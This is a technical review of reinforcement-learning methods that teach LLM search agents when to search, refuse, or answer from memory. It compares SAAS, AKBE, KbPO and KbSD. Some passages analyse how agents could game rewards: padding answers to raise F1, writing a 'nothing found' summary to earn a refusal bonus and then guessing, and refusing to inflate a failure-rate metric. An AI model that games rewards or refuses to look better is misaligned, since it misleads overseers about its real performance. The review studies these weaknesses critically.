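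Other evidence suggests that reasoning does more than justify a choice the model has already made. In *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026), a detector for unneeded tool calls in Qwen3-4B had an average precision of 0.083 (where 1 is perfect) before the model reasoned and 0.676 at the end of its reasoning. Missed calls were much easier to detect before the reasoning, with scores of 0.81 to 0.93 across the settings tested. If search agents work the same way, their written reasoning may better explain why they over-search than why they under-search, and under-searching is the more dangerous mistake.

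Mendi and Bent likewise found that their model's decision became readable during its reasoning. But the reasoning model missed 57.9% of the moments when it should have spoken, compared with 7.9% for a version trained to decide directly. AdaSearch doesn't show this trade-off. With Llama, a variant trained by imitation to write only "yes" or "no" did worse on both accuracy and F1, although the change of training method may explain that.

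None of these studies examined AdaSearch's own assessments. Replacing the reasoning and checking whether the verdict changes would be a more direct test than asking judges whether an explanation is present.

### One decision for a question with several steps

The agent must give a single "yes" or "no" for the whole question. On the earlier question about who was president when Citibank was founded, an agent may know every president but not the year. The right assessment is then "no", which moves the agent to the search prompt. It can still recall the president from memory, but the first stage of training used a plain outcome reward under this prompt, so the agent has no incentive to skip a second search for the president.

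A correct initial decision also doesn't prevent later mistakes. Asked when the director of *Panic 5 Bravo* was born, the agent rightly decided to search. It found a different film called *Panic*, assumed its director, Henry Bromell, was the right person, and looked up his birth year, 1947. The correct answer is 1978.

Luo (2026), in *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?*, estimated how many searches a better stopping rule could save. Whenever a 7B Search-R1 agent was about to search, a model tried to answer from the passages found so far. On 200 HotpotQA questions, the model already answered correctly before 27.3% of the searches, and these searches were spread over 70 questions. With no passages, it answered only 37 questions correctly, so on at least 33 of the 70, the answer became available only after a search. A decision made at the start could not skip the later searches on those questions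 while keeping the earlier ones.

Later searches are often worthwhile, though. *IG-Search* (2026) estimates how much information each search adds. On single-hop questions, the first search scored 1.18 and the second 0.24. On multi-hop questions, the first three scored 0.91, 0.68 and 0.31. A rule that stopped after one search would miss a lot of useful information on multi-hop questions.

Deciding only once whether to search doesn't reduce AdaSearch's accuracy much. With Qwen, AdaSearch trails Search-R1 by 3.1 points on single-hop benchmarks and by only 1.4 on multi-hop ones, and the pattern is the same with Llama. The main drawback is that, after the first search, the agent makes further searches it could have avoided.

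An agent could instead decide again after each search. *AutoSearch* (Sun, Chong and colleagues, 2026) tests an intermediate answer after every retrieval to find the fewest searches a question needs. But judging when to stop is also hard. Luo trained a separate model to decide when Search-R1 should stop, and on 800 new questions it removed only 3.7% of searches and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. Luo classed 27 of its 69 early stops as unsafe.

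## SAAS and AKBE: testing during training whether the model can do without search

SAAS and AKBE test whether the model can answer each question without search as the question comes up in training. The model attempts the question several times with search off and several times with search on, so the question is labeled by what the model knows at that step. IKEA instead sorts its questions into easy and hard before training starts, and AdaSearch labels each question once, between its two stages. SAAS uses its labels to set a search penalty, while AKBE uses its labels to choose rollouts for the model to imitate.

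### Why a fixed label goes stale

In the run by Tang and colleagues mentioned earlier, the share of questions within the model's knowledge boundary rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. Labels fixed at step 100 would therefore miss almost half of the questions the model knew at step 300, or more if it had forgotten some of what it knew at step 100. A reward based on those labels would keep treating searches on the missed questions as necessary.

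The shift was smaller in a 7B run by Chen and colleagues, who developed AKBE. Between the first 40 steps and steps 201 to 240, the share of questions the model got wrong both with and without search fell by 5.8 percentage points. The share it got right both ways rose by 4.2 points, more than any other category, and the share it got right only without search fell. Since the shares add up to 100%, the total share it could answer without search must have grown by 1.6 to 4.2 points.

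### Better recall or memorized answers?

The model may have memorized answers during training, or it may have become better at recalling facts already stored in its weights. Only better recall would help much on new questions. Tang and colleagues don't state which questions they counted, but their main runs go through the training set once, with 512 questions per step. If they counted each question when it came up in such a run, the model had not yet trained on that exact question.

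The same facts could still have appeared in other training questions. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained models to answer without search and removed every test question that shared a fact with a training question. A sample of 10,000 training questions from Natural Questions overlapped with 310 of the 3,610 test questions. A SAAS run has gone through about 150,000 questions by step 300, so the overlap there is probably much larger.

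Recall improved a lot even without the overlapping questions. Qwen2.5-7B went from 21.4% to 34.1% on Natural Questions when a language model judged the answers during training, but only to 25.1% when the reward required an exact match. The untrained model could already produce most of the newly correct answers when given 256 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) also found that training on rare facts helped models retrieve common facts that they previously could not.

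These gains are 12.7 and 3.7 points, and the rise in the SAAS run is 11.6 points. SAAS rewards answers by F1, a word-overlap score that is more lenient than exact match and stricter than a judge. Better recall could therefore explain the whole rise or only about a third of it. The rest would matter later because an agent that learned to skip searches on questions whose answers it had picked up in training might also skip them on similar-looking questions whose answers it had never seen.

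### A collapse under a fixed penalty

Tang and colleagues also tried a fixed penalty on search calls. The agent was less accurate than one trained on the outcome reward alone, and training collapsed around step 250 as the number of searches fell sharply. They conclude that the penalty suppressed searches the agent needed.

The timing fits how GRPO works, because a small penalty has the most influence when every rollout on a question is right, and such groups become more common as the agent improves. The decline can also reinforce itself, because once no rollout in a group searches, there is no successful search for the reward to favor.

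But this was a single run, and the paper does not give the size of the penalty. Lin and colleagues trained a similar penalty baseline for AdaSearch, which lost accuracy but showed no sign of collapse.

Search agents can also collapse without a search penalty. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes agents trained with plain GRPO whose output turned into garbled text and then endless repetition, possibly because negative advantages outweighed positive ones for almost all of training. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) lists several rival explanations. One is that right and wrong rollouts share so many actions that training against the wrong ones also suppresses good behavior.

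The F1 reward could be part of the problem. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* that agents trained with PPO on F1 alone learned to stop answering, because no answer and a wrong answer both earn zero. They prevented this by deducting 0.1 for a rollout without a search and 0.1 for one without an answer. But Tang and colleagues' outcome-only run kept its accuracy while their penalized run lost it, so their penalty probably did contribute.

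### How SAAS labels a question and sets the penalty

SAAS runs four rollouts with search off and four with search on. It then gives the question one of three labels:

- **No search:** at least two of the four search-off rollouts are right.
- **Need search:** no search-off rollout is right, but at least one search-on rollout is.
- **Undetermined:** anything else, which means either exactly one right answer with search off or no right answers at all.

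A model can get two out of four answers right by luck on a question it only half knows, so some questions will be labeled "no search" even though the model doesn't reliably know the answer.

Each rollout earns the F1 score of its answer. If the answer is fully correct, with an F1 of 1, SAAS adds a search term that depends on the label:

−αN for "no search"

−α max(0, N − Nmin) for "need search"

0 for "undetermined"

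N is the number of searches in the rollout, and Nmin is the smallest number in any correct search-on rollout for that question. Tang and colleagues set α to 0.05 and allow at most five searches. *SlimSearcher* (2026) similarly compares each correct rollout with the most efficient one, instead of applying a fixed penalty per tool call.

Because the penalty applies only to fully correct answers, an agent can't raise its reward by giving a wrong answer quickly. The restriction also means that an agent that searches many times can earn more with a slightly worse answer. On a "no search" question, a perfect answer after five searches earns 0.75. If the reference answer is "Seth Klarman", "investor Seth Klarman" has an F1 of 0.8 and isn't penalized, so the agent would earn more by adding the extra word. This probably matters little in practice because few rollouts use five searches.

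### One question worked through

Suppose the model is asked the earlier question about who was US president in the year Citibank was founded. Two of the four search-off rollouts correctly answer James Madison, so the label is "no search". With search on, three rollouts answer correctly, after one, two and three searches respectively, and the fourth searches once and wrongly answers Thomas Jefferson. The table shows the rewards for these four search-on rollouts under each label.

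| Search-on rollout | No search | Need search | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 search, right | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 searches, right | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 3 searches, right | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 1 search, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

SAAS trains with GRPO and computes advantages separately for the search-off and search-on groups. The search-on advantages are about (+0.70, +0.57, +0.45, −1.72) under the "no search" label and (+0.70, +0.58, +0.45, −1.73) under the "need search" label. The two labels therefore have almost the same effect on training.

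This holds beyond the example. A correct rollout never uses fewer than Nmin searches, so its "need search" penalty is always α(N − Nmin), which is the "no search" penalty minus αNmin. The amount subtracted is the same for every correct rollout in the group. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so the difference between the two penalties disappears if all four rollouts are correct, and almost disappears if some are wrong.

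In practice, the labels therefore affect the penalty only by exempting questions where exactly one search-off rollout is right. "Undetermined" also covers questions where all eight rollouts fail, but those have no correct answer to penalize. Tang and colleagues give the same rules on their code page, so the published formulas do not seem to be a simplification.

SAAS can still teach an agent to skip searches on the right questions, though mostly by rewarding correct answers. A search-on rollout that skips the search will usually be right and earn the highest reward in its group if the model knows the answer, but will usually be wrong and earn little or nothing if it doesn't. If the model doesn't know the answer but a rollout guesses it without searching, Nmin drops to 0 and SAAS deducts 0.05 for every search on that question, even though all four search-off attempts failed.

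The search-off rollouts also train the model to answer from memory. A training step covers 512 questions and 4,096 rollouts, so all eight rollouts per question enter the update. This resembles the search-free training by Yang and colleagues, and it could improve recall regardless of the labels.

### Learning to search first, then to search less

SAAS first trains the agent on F1 alone until its validation score stops improving, then adds the penalty in a second stage. Liu and colleagues, whose team included several of the SAAS researchers, had already used this kind of schedule in BAPO, where the reward for saying "I don't know" takes full effect only after accuracy levels off.

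The earlier decision rule explains why the order matters. An agent that writes poor queries gains little accuracy from searching, so s is barely above m and even a small penalty favors memory. After the first stage, searching helps more, so the agent has more reason to keep searching. With the 3B model, the average number of searches dropped from about 2.0 to below 1.0 once the penalty began, while F1 dipped slightly and then held steady.

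Without the separate stages, the 3B agent's accuracy fell from 45.8% to 40.9%, and its searches per question fell from 1.13 to 0.95. This is the largest effect in the ablations, which suggests that the timing of the penalty matters more than the labels.

By the end of the first stage, though, few rollouts still skip search, so the second stage has few examples of skipping to reward. If each search-on rollout has a 5% chance of skipping, about 19% of groups of four contain at least one that does. With 512 questions per step, that is evidently enough for learning to begin.

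### Half the searches for about a point of accuracy

Tang and colleagues tested the agents on the usual seven benchmarks and had GPT-4 judge the answers. In the table, "plain fine-tuning" means training the model to imitate its own correct rollouts, some with search and some without.

| Agent | 3B: accuracy, % | 3B: searches | 7B: accuracy, % | 7B: searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAAS | 45.8 | 1.13 | 48.7 | 0.97 |
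| HiPRAG | 43.6 | 1.89 | 49.8 | 2.19 |
| Search-R1 | 41.2 | 1.47 | 42.9 | 1.25 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 40.6 | 1.63 | 45.7 | 1.56 |
| GRPO, outcome reward only | 46.5 | 2.26 | 50.2 | 2.94 |

SAAS beats HiPRAG with the 3B model and trails it slightly with the 7B model, with far fewer searches in both cases. Outcome-only GRPO, in the last row, is the best comparison because the same team trained those agents with the same algorithm but without the search penalty. It is more accurate than SAAS with both models, and also with Qwen3-4B, where it scores 53.6% with 2.21 searches and SAAS scores 52.8% with 1.25.

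SAAS therefore lowers accuracy slightly. Across the three models, it answers one fewer question correctly for every 120 to 160 searches it saves. Many users would accept that, especially if searches are slow or expensive.

With the 7B model, accuracy falls by an average of only 0.3 points on the three single-hop benchmarks, but by 4.0 points on HotpotQA, 3.3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 2.7 on MuSiQue, where the agent has to combine several facts. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the average number of searches drops from 3.86 to 1.18. Many of the eliminated searches were surely redundant, but the agent seems to have dropped some it needed too.

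### What SAAS still looks up, and what it no longer does

The 7B SAAS agent still searches on 45.9% of the questions that it could answer from memory. This is a big improvement on outcome-only GRPO, which searches on all of them, but plain fine-tuning lowers the figure to 52.5% without any reinforcement learning. On HotpotQA, fine-tuning does slightly better than SAAS, at 40.0% against 40.7%. SAAS has a clearer lead on redundant searches, which make up 6.3% of its searches and 14.8% of the fine-tuned agent's.

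The 45.9% figure probably makes SAAS look a little worse than it is. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the benchmarks, the agent searches on 78.0% of the questions it could answer from memory. But many of its correct answers from memory there are likely to be lucky guesses, and searching makes sense when the agent would otherwise be guessing.

Tang and colleagues do not report under-search, which is how often the agent skips a search when its memory is wrong. Their four measures are accuracy, number of searches, searches on questions the model could answer from memory, and redundant searches.

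Their figures for Natural Questions allow a rough estimate of how often the agent skips search when its memory is wrong. The 7B agent averages 0.74 searches per question, so it must skip search on at least 26% of questions. It skips search on 47.4% of the questions it can answer from memory. If it knows 28.2% of the answers, as the untrained model did, these correct skips make up about 13% of all questions. On at least another 13%, it skips search although its memory is wrong. If training raised its knowledge to 34%, the level that Yang and colleagues reached with the same model, that minimum would still be about 10%.

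By this estimate, at least four in ten of the answers given without searching were wrong. Searching might not have corrected many of them, since outcome-only GRPO made 2.32 searches per question and scored only half a point higher than SAAS. But HiPRAG scored 56.0% on the same benchmark, against 47.8% for SAAS, so a better search agent could have found some of the correct answers that SAAS missed.

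### AKBE: examples to imitate instead of a penalty

Chen and colleagues object to any reward that depends on the number of searches, because an agent can then increase its reward by searching less on every question. Their main evidence comes from OTC-PO, an earlier method that adds a reward for using tools productively. With Qwen3-4B, OTC-PO cut searches from 3.16 to 2.06 on multi-hop questions, which need several searches, and exact match fell from 45.40% to 41.27%. On single-hop questions, it cut searches by more than a quarter with almost no loss of accuracy.

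AKBE keeps the ordinary outcome reward and adds a supervised loss. For each question, the model makes 16 rollouts with search on and eight with search off, and GRPO trains on the 16. AKBE then picks at most one of the 24 as an example to imitate:

| Category | Any right with search on? | Any right with search off? | Example to imitate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-dependent | yes | no | the correct search-on rollout with the fewest searches |
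| Efficiency | yes | yes | a random correct search-off rollout |
| Hallucination | no | yes | a random correct search-off rollout |
| Both wrong | no | no | none |

Among the opening examples, the question about the album *Donker Mag* is an efficiency case, since the model named the group with and without search. The question about the investor at the Baupost Group is tool-dependent. The question of whether Maurice Pialat or Arline Burks Gant died first is a hallucination case, because the agent confused Gant with someone else after searching.

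The total loss is

loss = GRPO loss + λ × (AKBE loss)

AKBE loss = −Σ log π(y* | q)

where y* is the chosen rollout for question q and π is the probability that the model gives to it. The AKBE loss falls as the model becomes more likely to write the chosen rollouts. It only ever pushes their probability up, so it never directly penalizes a correct answer because it used a search.

It can still teach bad habits, because one right answer in eight is enough to put a question in the efficiency or hallucination category. In a hallucination case, all 16 search-on rollouts failed, so the question is often hard and a right answer from memory is more likely to be luck. The model's reasoning about Gant was openly tentative, yet AKBE selects it as an example for the model to imitate.

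Chen and colleagues set λ to 0.05. They argue that it should be about 1/16 so that one example doesn't outweigh 16 rollouts, but their condition for balancing the two gradients gives a value above 1, and accuracy falls sharply once λ exceeds 0.2. The case for 0.05 is therefore mainly experimental. It was the smallest value they tried, so a smaller one might work better.

### Fewer repeated searches, but still a first one

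With Qwen3-4B, AKBE raises exact match by an average of 1.85 points over seven benchmarks and reduces searches by 18%, compared with the same training without the extra loss. Unlike SAAS, it improves both accuracy and efficiency. More than a third of the average gain comes from Bamboogle, where AKBE answers only six more of the 125 questions correctly. The average gain on the other six benchmarks is about 1.4 points.

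AKBE also helps with other training algorithms, though the gains are smaller. When Chen and colleagues added it to three alternatives to GRPO, multi-hop accuracy rose by 0.36 to 0.55 points, and the number of searches still fell. Despite the extra rollouts, an AKBE step took 15% less time on average than a GRPO step, because search-off rollouts are quick and the search-on rollouts became shorter.

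With the 7B model, the average number of searches per question falls from 3.77 to 2.94 on multi-hop questions, but only from 1.05 to 1.00 on single-hop questions. The agent most likely searches once on nearly every single-hop question, whether or not it knows the answer, although a mix of zero and two searches could also average 1.00. There is therefore little sign that it learned to skip the first search. The 7B SAAS agent averages 0.77 searches on the same three benchmarks.

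This is a little surprising, because AKBE supplies examples without a search even when every search-on rollout searches. The outcome reward may outweigh these examples, since it still favors searching wherever that helps even slightly. The prompt could also matter, because the search-off rollouts come from a prompt that doesn't mention a search engine, and the loss formula doesn't show which prompt the model is given when it learns to imitate them. If it is given the search-off prompt, it learns to answer from memory when it can't search, which is different from learning to skip an available search.

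AKBE's evaluation doesn't measure under-search either. Besides exact match and the number of searches, it reports correct answers per search, a ratio that can improve when an agent skips searches it needs. OTC-PO has the best ratio on multi-hop questions with both models, although it is less accurate than every other method trained by reinforcement learning.

### Which examples protect accuracy

Chen and colleagues removed categories of examples in turn and tested the 4B agent on multi-hop questions:

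| Version | Exact match, % | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO only | 45.40 | 3.16 |
| Full AKBE | 46.86 | 2.60 |
| No tool-dependent examples | 43.56 | 2.15 |
| No efficiency examples | 46.50 | 2.92 |
| No hallucination examples | 46.55 | 2.58 |
| Tool-dependent examples only | 46.02 | 2.85 |

Without tool-dependent examples, accuracy falls below that of plain GRPO. The remaining examples all show answers from memory, and the agent learns to search too little even though its reward has not changed. Leaving the reward alone is therefore not enough to prevent under-search, and training must also include successful searches on questions the agent can't answer from memory.

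Tool-dependent examples alone account for more than half of the saving in searches, from 3.16 to 2.85. These examples show the agent reaching the answer in as few searches as possible, but never skipping search. The differences of about 0.3 points from removing the other two categories are too small to mean much.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues made the loss also discourage extra searches by pairing each chosen rollout with an incorrect or inefficient one that used many searches, and training the model to prefer the chosen one. This version outperformed plain GRPO between steps 80 and 140 but collapsed soon after step 150. Their explanation is that the paired rollouts share much of their search behavior, so making the rejected one less likely gradually suppresses searching in general. This makes the collapse under the fixed penalty more believable, because training against searches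 was risky here too, even though the reward was unchanged.

### Do updated labels beat fixed ones?

Tang and colleagues tested this by labeling the questions with the untrained 3B model and keeping those labels throughout training. Accuracy fell from 45.8% to 42.8%, and the average number of searches fell from 1.13 to 1.07. They attributed the drop in accuracy to labels that no longer matched the model as it changed.

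The number of searches doesn't fit that explanation very well. The untrained model knows less, so its labels should have been too tolerant of searching, yet the agent searched slightly less. The formulas also make "no search" and "need search" nearly equivalent, which leaves little room for a wrong label to do damage. (The fixed version may have kept the untrained model's minimum search counts as well, and those would matter more.)

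The main runs set the "no search" threshold at two right answers out of four. Requiring one gave 43.1% accuracy, requiring three gave 43.7%, and requiring all four gave 43.0%. A stricter threshold exempts more questions from the penalty, so accuracy should have moved toward plain GRPO's 46.5%, but it fell. Differences of two or three points between runs may therefore be mostly chance, and the drop with fixed labels is about that size. The team also compared the thresholds on the same seven benchmarks used for the main results, which probably makes the chosen setting look a bit better than it is.

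Chen and colleagues also tested labels that err in the other direction, overestimating how much the model can answer without search. They took all the examples from an agent that had finished GRPO training, which knows more than the model does early in training. Accuracy was about one point lower than with updated examples on multi-hop questions, and 0.5 to 0.8 points lower on single-hop ones. The agent also searched less on multi-hop questions, as one would expect from such labels.

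The AKBE comparison is the more convincing of the two, because updated examples did better with both models and both kinds of question. But it changes who wrote the examples as well as the age of the labels. Another version of the model wrote the fixed examples, and imitating them may be less useful than imitating the model's current rollouts. In AdaSearch, the joint version with updated labels did worse than the two-stage version. A cleaner test would use the model's current rollouts as examples in both versions and change only whether old or new labels decide which ones the model imitates.

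## KbPO: rewarding the right source when search itself may fail

The methods so far mostly test whether an agent's memory is good enough to answer a question. But a search can fail too, and sometimes neither memory nor search has the answer. KbPO (Knowledge boundary Policy Optimization), which Feng, Jiang and colleagues introduced in *Trust Within?* (2026), rewards an agent for relying on whichever source is good and for saying "I don't know" when neither is.

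Refusals need their own reward because outcome rewards teach models to refuse less often. Liu and colleagues told two versions of a 7B Qwen model that they could answer "I don't know". The original model gave that answer on 18.75% of questions, while a version trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers gave it on 3.65%.

*Divide-Then-Align* (2025) had sorted questions into four groups by whether the model's memory held the answer and whether the retrieved passages did, and trained models on preferred responses for each group. KbPO turns a similar grouping into a reward for search agents.

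### Measuring memory and search results

Before training, the starting model answers each question five times with search off. This no-search probe gives two numbers:

- **Parametric certainty (μ)** is the share of the five answers that match the reference answer. Memory counts as reliable if μ is at least 0.6, which means three right answers out of five.
- **Semantic stability (σ)** is how similar the five answers are to each other. An encoder turns each answer into a vector, and σ is the average cosine similarity over all ten pairs.

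During training, a judge model gives the retrieved passages a retrieval quality score, ρ, from 0 to 1. Search results count as good if ρ is at least 0.5.

That threshold is surprisingly low, since the judge's instructions define 0.5 as partial information that is not enough to answer the question. If the model doesn't know the answer and the passages score exactly 0.5, KbPO still treats relying on them as correct and refusing as a mistake.

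### Four cases

Together, μ and ρ put each question into one of four cases:

| Memory | Search results | Target behavior |
|---|---|---|
| reliable | good | combine the two |
| unreliable | good | rely on the search results |
| reliable | poor | trust memory |
| unreliable | poor | refuse to answer |

Feng and colleagues give an example of each. In the example of combining sources, the agent had to decide which film's director died first, *The Admiral Was a Lady* or *The Whales of August*. It found a page about the first film, added what it knew about film history, and correctly chose *The Admiral Was a Lady*.

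In the example of relying on search, the agent had to say whether Haldor Lillenas or Holly Broadbent Sr. died later. It first guessed Lillenas. Its searches then returned death years of 1959 for Lillenas and 2001 for Broadbent, and it correctly changed its answer to Broadbent.

In the example of trusting memory, the agent had to say whether *Vadakakku Oru Hridayam* or *The $1,000,000 Reward* had the younger director. The search engine returned a page about an award for medical directors. The agent noted that the page was irrelevant and correctly answered *Vadakakku Oru Hridayam*.

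In the example of refusing, the question asked for the child of the director of the 1988 film *Evidence*. The search engine found a musician who performs as Evidence, and the agent answered "I don't know".

Three of these four questions have only two possible answers. A model that guesses at random on such a question gets at least three out of five right half the time, so μ alone would label its memory reliable on half of them. Feng and colleagues don't use σ to set the label, but they do use it to choose training questions. Among questions with reliable memory, they prefer those where the model's answers are similar, which removes many lucky guesses.

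Among questions where the model's memory is unreliable, KbPO favors those where its answers differ. This makes the labels cleaner but tends to remove questions that the model gets wrong in the same way every time. Tan and colleagues found that these errors are the hardest to detect from a model's uncertainty, so the agent gets the least practice on the questions where its memory is most misleading.

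### The reward and the judge

After each search, the agent writes a short summary of what it learned. The judge reads the summary and decides which of the four behaviors it shows. The alignment reward is

+α if the behavior matches the target

−α if it doesn't

with α set to 1. The agent also earns the F1 score of its final answer and small rewards for correct formatting.

The appendix gives a different, graded version of the reward. The agent earns 1.0 for combining the sources, 1.0 for relying on search, 0.5 for a correct refusal, and 0.2 for trusting memory. It loses 1.0 for answering when neither source is good and 0.5 for ignoring good search results. Feng and colleagues explain that too large a reward for trusting memory encourages hallucination, while too large a reward for refusing makes the agent less helpful.

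The alignment reward's weight is also unclear. The paper describes it as part of the process reward, which has a weight of 0.2, but the follow-up paper's formula adds it at full weight. This difference can change whether a right answer earns more than a wrong one. Suppose memory is reliable and the search results are good, and the ±α rule applies to two rollouts. The first copies the right answer from a passage without adding anything from memory, and the second combines both sources but gets the answer wrong. At a weight of 0.2, the first earns 0.8 and the second earns 0.2, but at full weight the first earns 0 and the second earns 1.

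Another weakness is that the judge classifies the agent's summary, not its final answer. The judge is instructed to count a summary as a refusal if it states that the information is missing. An agent could therefore write that it found nothing, collect the refusal bonus, and then guess anyway in case the guess is right. The judge might also misclassify the paper's example of trusting memory as a refusal, because that summary states only that the director was not in the search results and that the page was irrelevant.

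To check the judge, Feng and colleagues compared three large models on all 35,583 training questions and found correlations above 0.87. They then averaged the three models' retrieval scores and took a majority vote on behavior. Agreement between judges is reassuring about random noise, but all three could share the same blind spot about summaries. (Correlation is also an odd measure for the behaviors, which are four categories with no natural order.)

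### Can an agent earn the bonus without searching?

KbPO prescribes trusting memory only when the search results are poor, and an agent normally has to search to find out whether they are. When the model knows the answer and the search engine also returns good results, the target is to combine both sources. So the reward doesn't encourage skipping a search when memory is enough, which the other boundary rewards are meant to do.

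An agent that never searches may be unable to earn the alignment bonus, because the agent is prompted to write a summary only after a search and the judge needs that summary to classify the rollout. However, the judge's instructions also cover empty search results, assigning them a retrieval score of 0 and classing a confident answer as memory. If training sends rollouts without a search to the judge, the agent can earn the bonus on any known question by skipping search, which makes the question a "trust memory" case.

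Even then, the graded version gives 0.2 for skipping the search and 1.0 for searching and combining. The ±α rule gives the same reward for both, except that an agent that searches risks a penalty if the judge decides that it only copied from the passage. This slightly favors skipping the search, apparently unintentionally. The formatting rewards favor searching, since every valid search call receives 0.10 before weighting, and GRPO can magnify even a difference that small.

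KbPO therefore teaches an agent mainly which source to believe, and little about when to search. Feng and colleagues report no search counts, so there is no direct evidence on whether their agent searches more or less than others.

### A failure rate that counts every refusal as a success

Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on harder versions of HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA questions, made by adding facts that the agent must look up and replacing precise details with vague ones. Their main measure is

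failure rate = 100% − (F1 + refusal rate)

With the 7B model, KbPO has a reported average failure rate of 57.99% over nine benchmarks, compared with 69.32% for Search-R1. The nine published KbPO scores average 58.2%, slightly higher than the reported figure. With the 3B model, the rates are 64.32% for KbPO and 72.22% for Search-R1.

The paper defines the refusal rate in two ways. The main text counts every explicit refusal, while the caption of the results table counts only correct ones. The 3B results show that the paper used the main text's definition. The paper also lists F1 and refusals separately for that model, and F1 plus all refusals exactly equals the published result on every benchmark.

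By this measure, an agent that refused every question would have a failure rate of zero. Refusing also beats answering whenever the agent is less than certain, because a refusal always scores 1.

The table breaks down the 3B scores. The "combined" columns are F1 plus refusals, and the paper doesn't split Search-R1's score into the two. FRAMES and GAIA are sets of difficult questions for research agents and general assistants.

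| Benchmark | KbPO: F1 | KbPO: refusals, % | KbPO: combined | Search-R1: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 44.0 | 16.1 | 60.1 | 55.1 |
| HotpotQA | 29.0 | 13.4 | 42.4 | 37.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 26.7 | 2.8 | 29.5 | 29.9 |
| Bamboogle | 23.1 | 8.8 | 31.9 | 29.9 |
| Natural Questions | 21.6 | 9.9 | 31.5 | 34.7 |
| PopQA | 19.1 | 7.8 | 26.9 | 34.2 |
| MuSiQue | 13.0 | 25.6 | 38.6 | 13.5 |
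| FRAMES | 12.3 | 25.1 | 37.4 | 10.8 |
| GAIA | 5.3 | 17.5 | 22.8 | 4.7 |
| Average | 21.6 | 14.1 | 35.7 | 27.8 |

How the agents compare in accuracy depends on how often Search-R1 refused to answer. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a 7B Search-R1 agent never refused on four benchmarks. If the 3B agent here didn't either, its F1 on TriviaQA is 55.1, 11 points above KbPO's. KbPO would be less accurate even on the questions it chose to answer, with an F1 of about 52. Averaged over the nine benchmarks, Search-R1 would be about six points ahead. KbPO would have the higher average F1 only if Search-R1 had refused more than 6% of the questions.

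Almost all of KbPO's average lead comes from MuSiQue, FRAMES and GAIA, where it refuses a lot. Those refusals may well be useful, because most answers there would have been wrong (Search-R1 scores at most 13.5 on any of the three). But an agent could get the same benefit by refusing a fifth of hard-looking questions at random. KbPO's agent also refuses twice as often on TriviaQA, its best benchmark, as on PopQA, where its F1 is less than half as high. On XBench, a tenth benchmark excluded from the average, it refuses 45% of the questions and scores an F1 of 0 on the rest.

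### Better ways to count refusals

Liu and colleagues use a measure that an agent can't win by refusing everything. It mixes accuracy on all questions with accuracy on answered questions, and it simplifies to

reliability = accuracy × (1 + refusal rate)

With F1 in place of accuracy, an agent that always refuses scores zero, and the 3B KbPO agent averages about 24.3. Search-R1 would score 27.8 if it never refused, and would stay ahead unless it refused more than about 4% of questions. So the ranking of the two agents may depend entirely on how one counts refusals.

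Liu and colleagues also checked whether their own agent, BAPO, refused the right questions. They looked at how an agent trained only on right answers did on the questions BAPO refused. That agent failed on about 75% of them, so roughly a quarter of BAPO's refusals were on questions that another agent could answer. KbPO needs the same test, because its published figures don't show how many refusals replaced a wrong answer.

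The size of the refusal reward matters too. When Liu and colleagues gave a 3B agent a fixed 0.5 for every refusal, it refused 53.1% of questions and its accuracy was only 30.6%. With BAPO's delayed reward, which a refusal earns only if no rollout in the group is correct, it refused 16.8% and its accuracy was 44.8%, compared with 45.1% under ordinary GRPO. An agent can evidently learn to refuse without losing much accuracy, which makes KbPO's low F1 scores harder to excuse.

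KbPO's ablations are more encouraging because they report F1 without refusals. Over five benchmarks, the 3B agent averages 28.1 with the alignment reward and 20.8 without it. The reward therefore improves answers as well as encouraging refusals, at least within this training setup. But 20.8 is weak compared with Search-R1's combined score, which averages 38.2 on the same benchmarks, so the alignment reward may be partly fixing problems that a better-trained agent wouldn't have.

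### KbSD: learning from a copy of the model with hints

In the follow-up, *KbSD*, Feng, Jiang and Wu (2026) keep the four cases and add examples for the agent to imitate. They argue that a reward at the end of a rollout penalizes a bad decision without showing the agent how to reach a better one. This is a problem under GRPO because the alignment penalty cancels out if the agent answers in all five rollouts of a group when it should refuse.

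KbSD (Knowledge boundary Self-Distillation) uses the same model as teacher and student. The teacher gets a hint before the question, containing μ, σ, ρ and the target behavior. The student, which is the agent in training, sees only the question and learns to respond as the teacher does. For example, if the target behavior is to refuse, the teacher may write out how the search results fall short before saying "I don't know".

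There are two ways to bring the student closer to the teacher. In forward distillation, the teacher writes a response and the student learns to make it more likely:

L_forward = −average of Σ log π_student(token)

In reverse distillation, the student writes the response, and training makes it less likely where the teacher would not have written it:

L_reverse = average of Σ log [π_student(token) ÷ π_teacher(token)]

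KbSD uses forward distillation for refusals, because there are many good ways to explain that the evidence is insufficient. It uses reverse distillation when the agent should combine sources, because Feng and colleagues expect good responses to be more alike in that case. It mixes both losses in the other two cases. KbSD adds the distillation loss, with a weight of 0.1, to the KbPO rewards, and also adds a new penalty for refusing when at least one source is good.

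The teacher may see the reference answer. The paper's introduction lists it among the hints, but the formula for the hint leaves it out. If the teacher does see the answer, the student could learn to confidently state facts it doesn't know. The rewritten solutions in R1-Searcher++ carry a similar risk.

### Large gains on the same measure

KbSD lowers the average failure rate from 64.32% to 47.60% with the 3B model and from 57.99% to 41.18% with the 7B model. But Feng and colleagues don't report F1 and refusals separately this time, so we can't tell how much of the 17-point improvement comes from accuracy.

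The gain on GAIA is the most suspicious. The 7B agent's combined score rises from 28.1 to 58.3, while Search-R1 scores 10.1. Many GAIA questions require live web pages or attached files, but this agent can search only a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so most of its score probably comes from refusals.

On PopQA, the 3B agent's combined score rises from 26.9 to 54.4, and the paper describes refusals there as low. If the refusal rate stayed near KbPO's 7.8%, F1 would have risen from 19 to about 47. However, the paper gives no refusal figures, and its description lists the same easy and hard benchmarks as the KbPO paper, so it is weak evidence that refusals were low.

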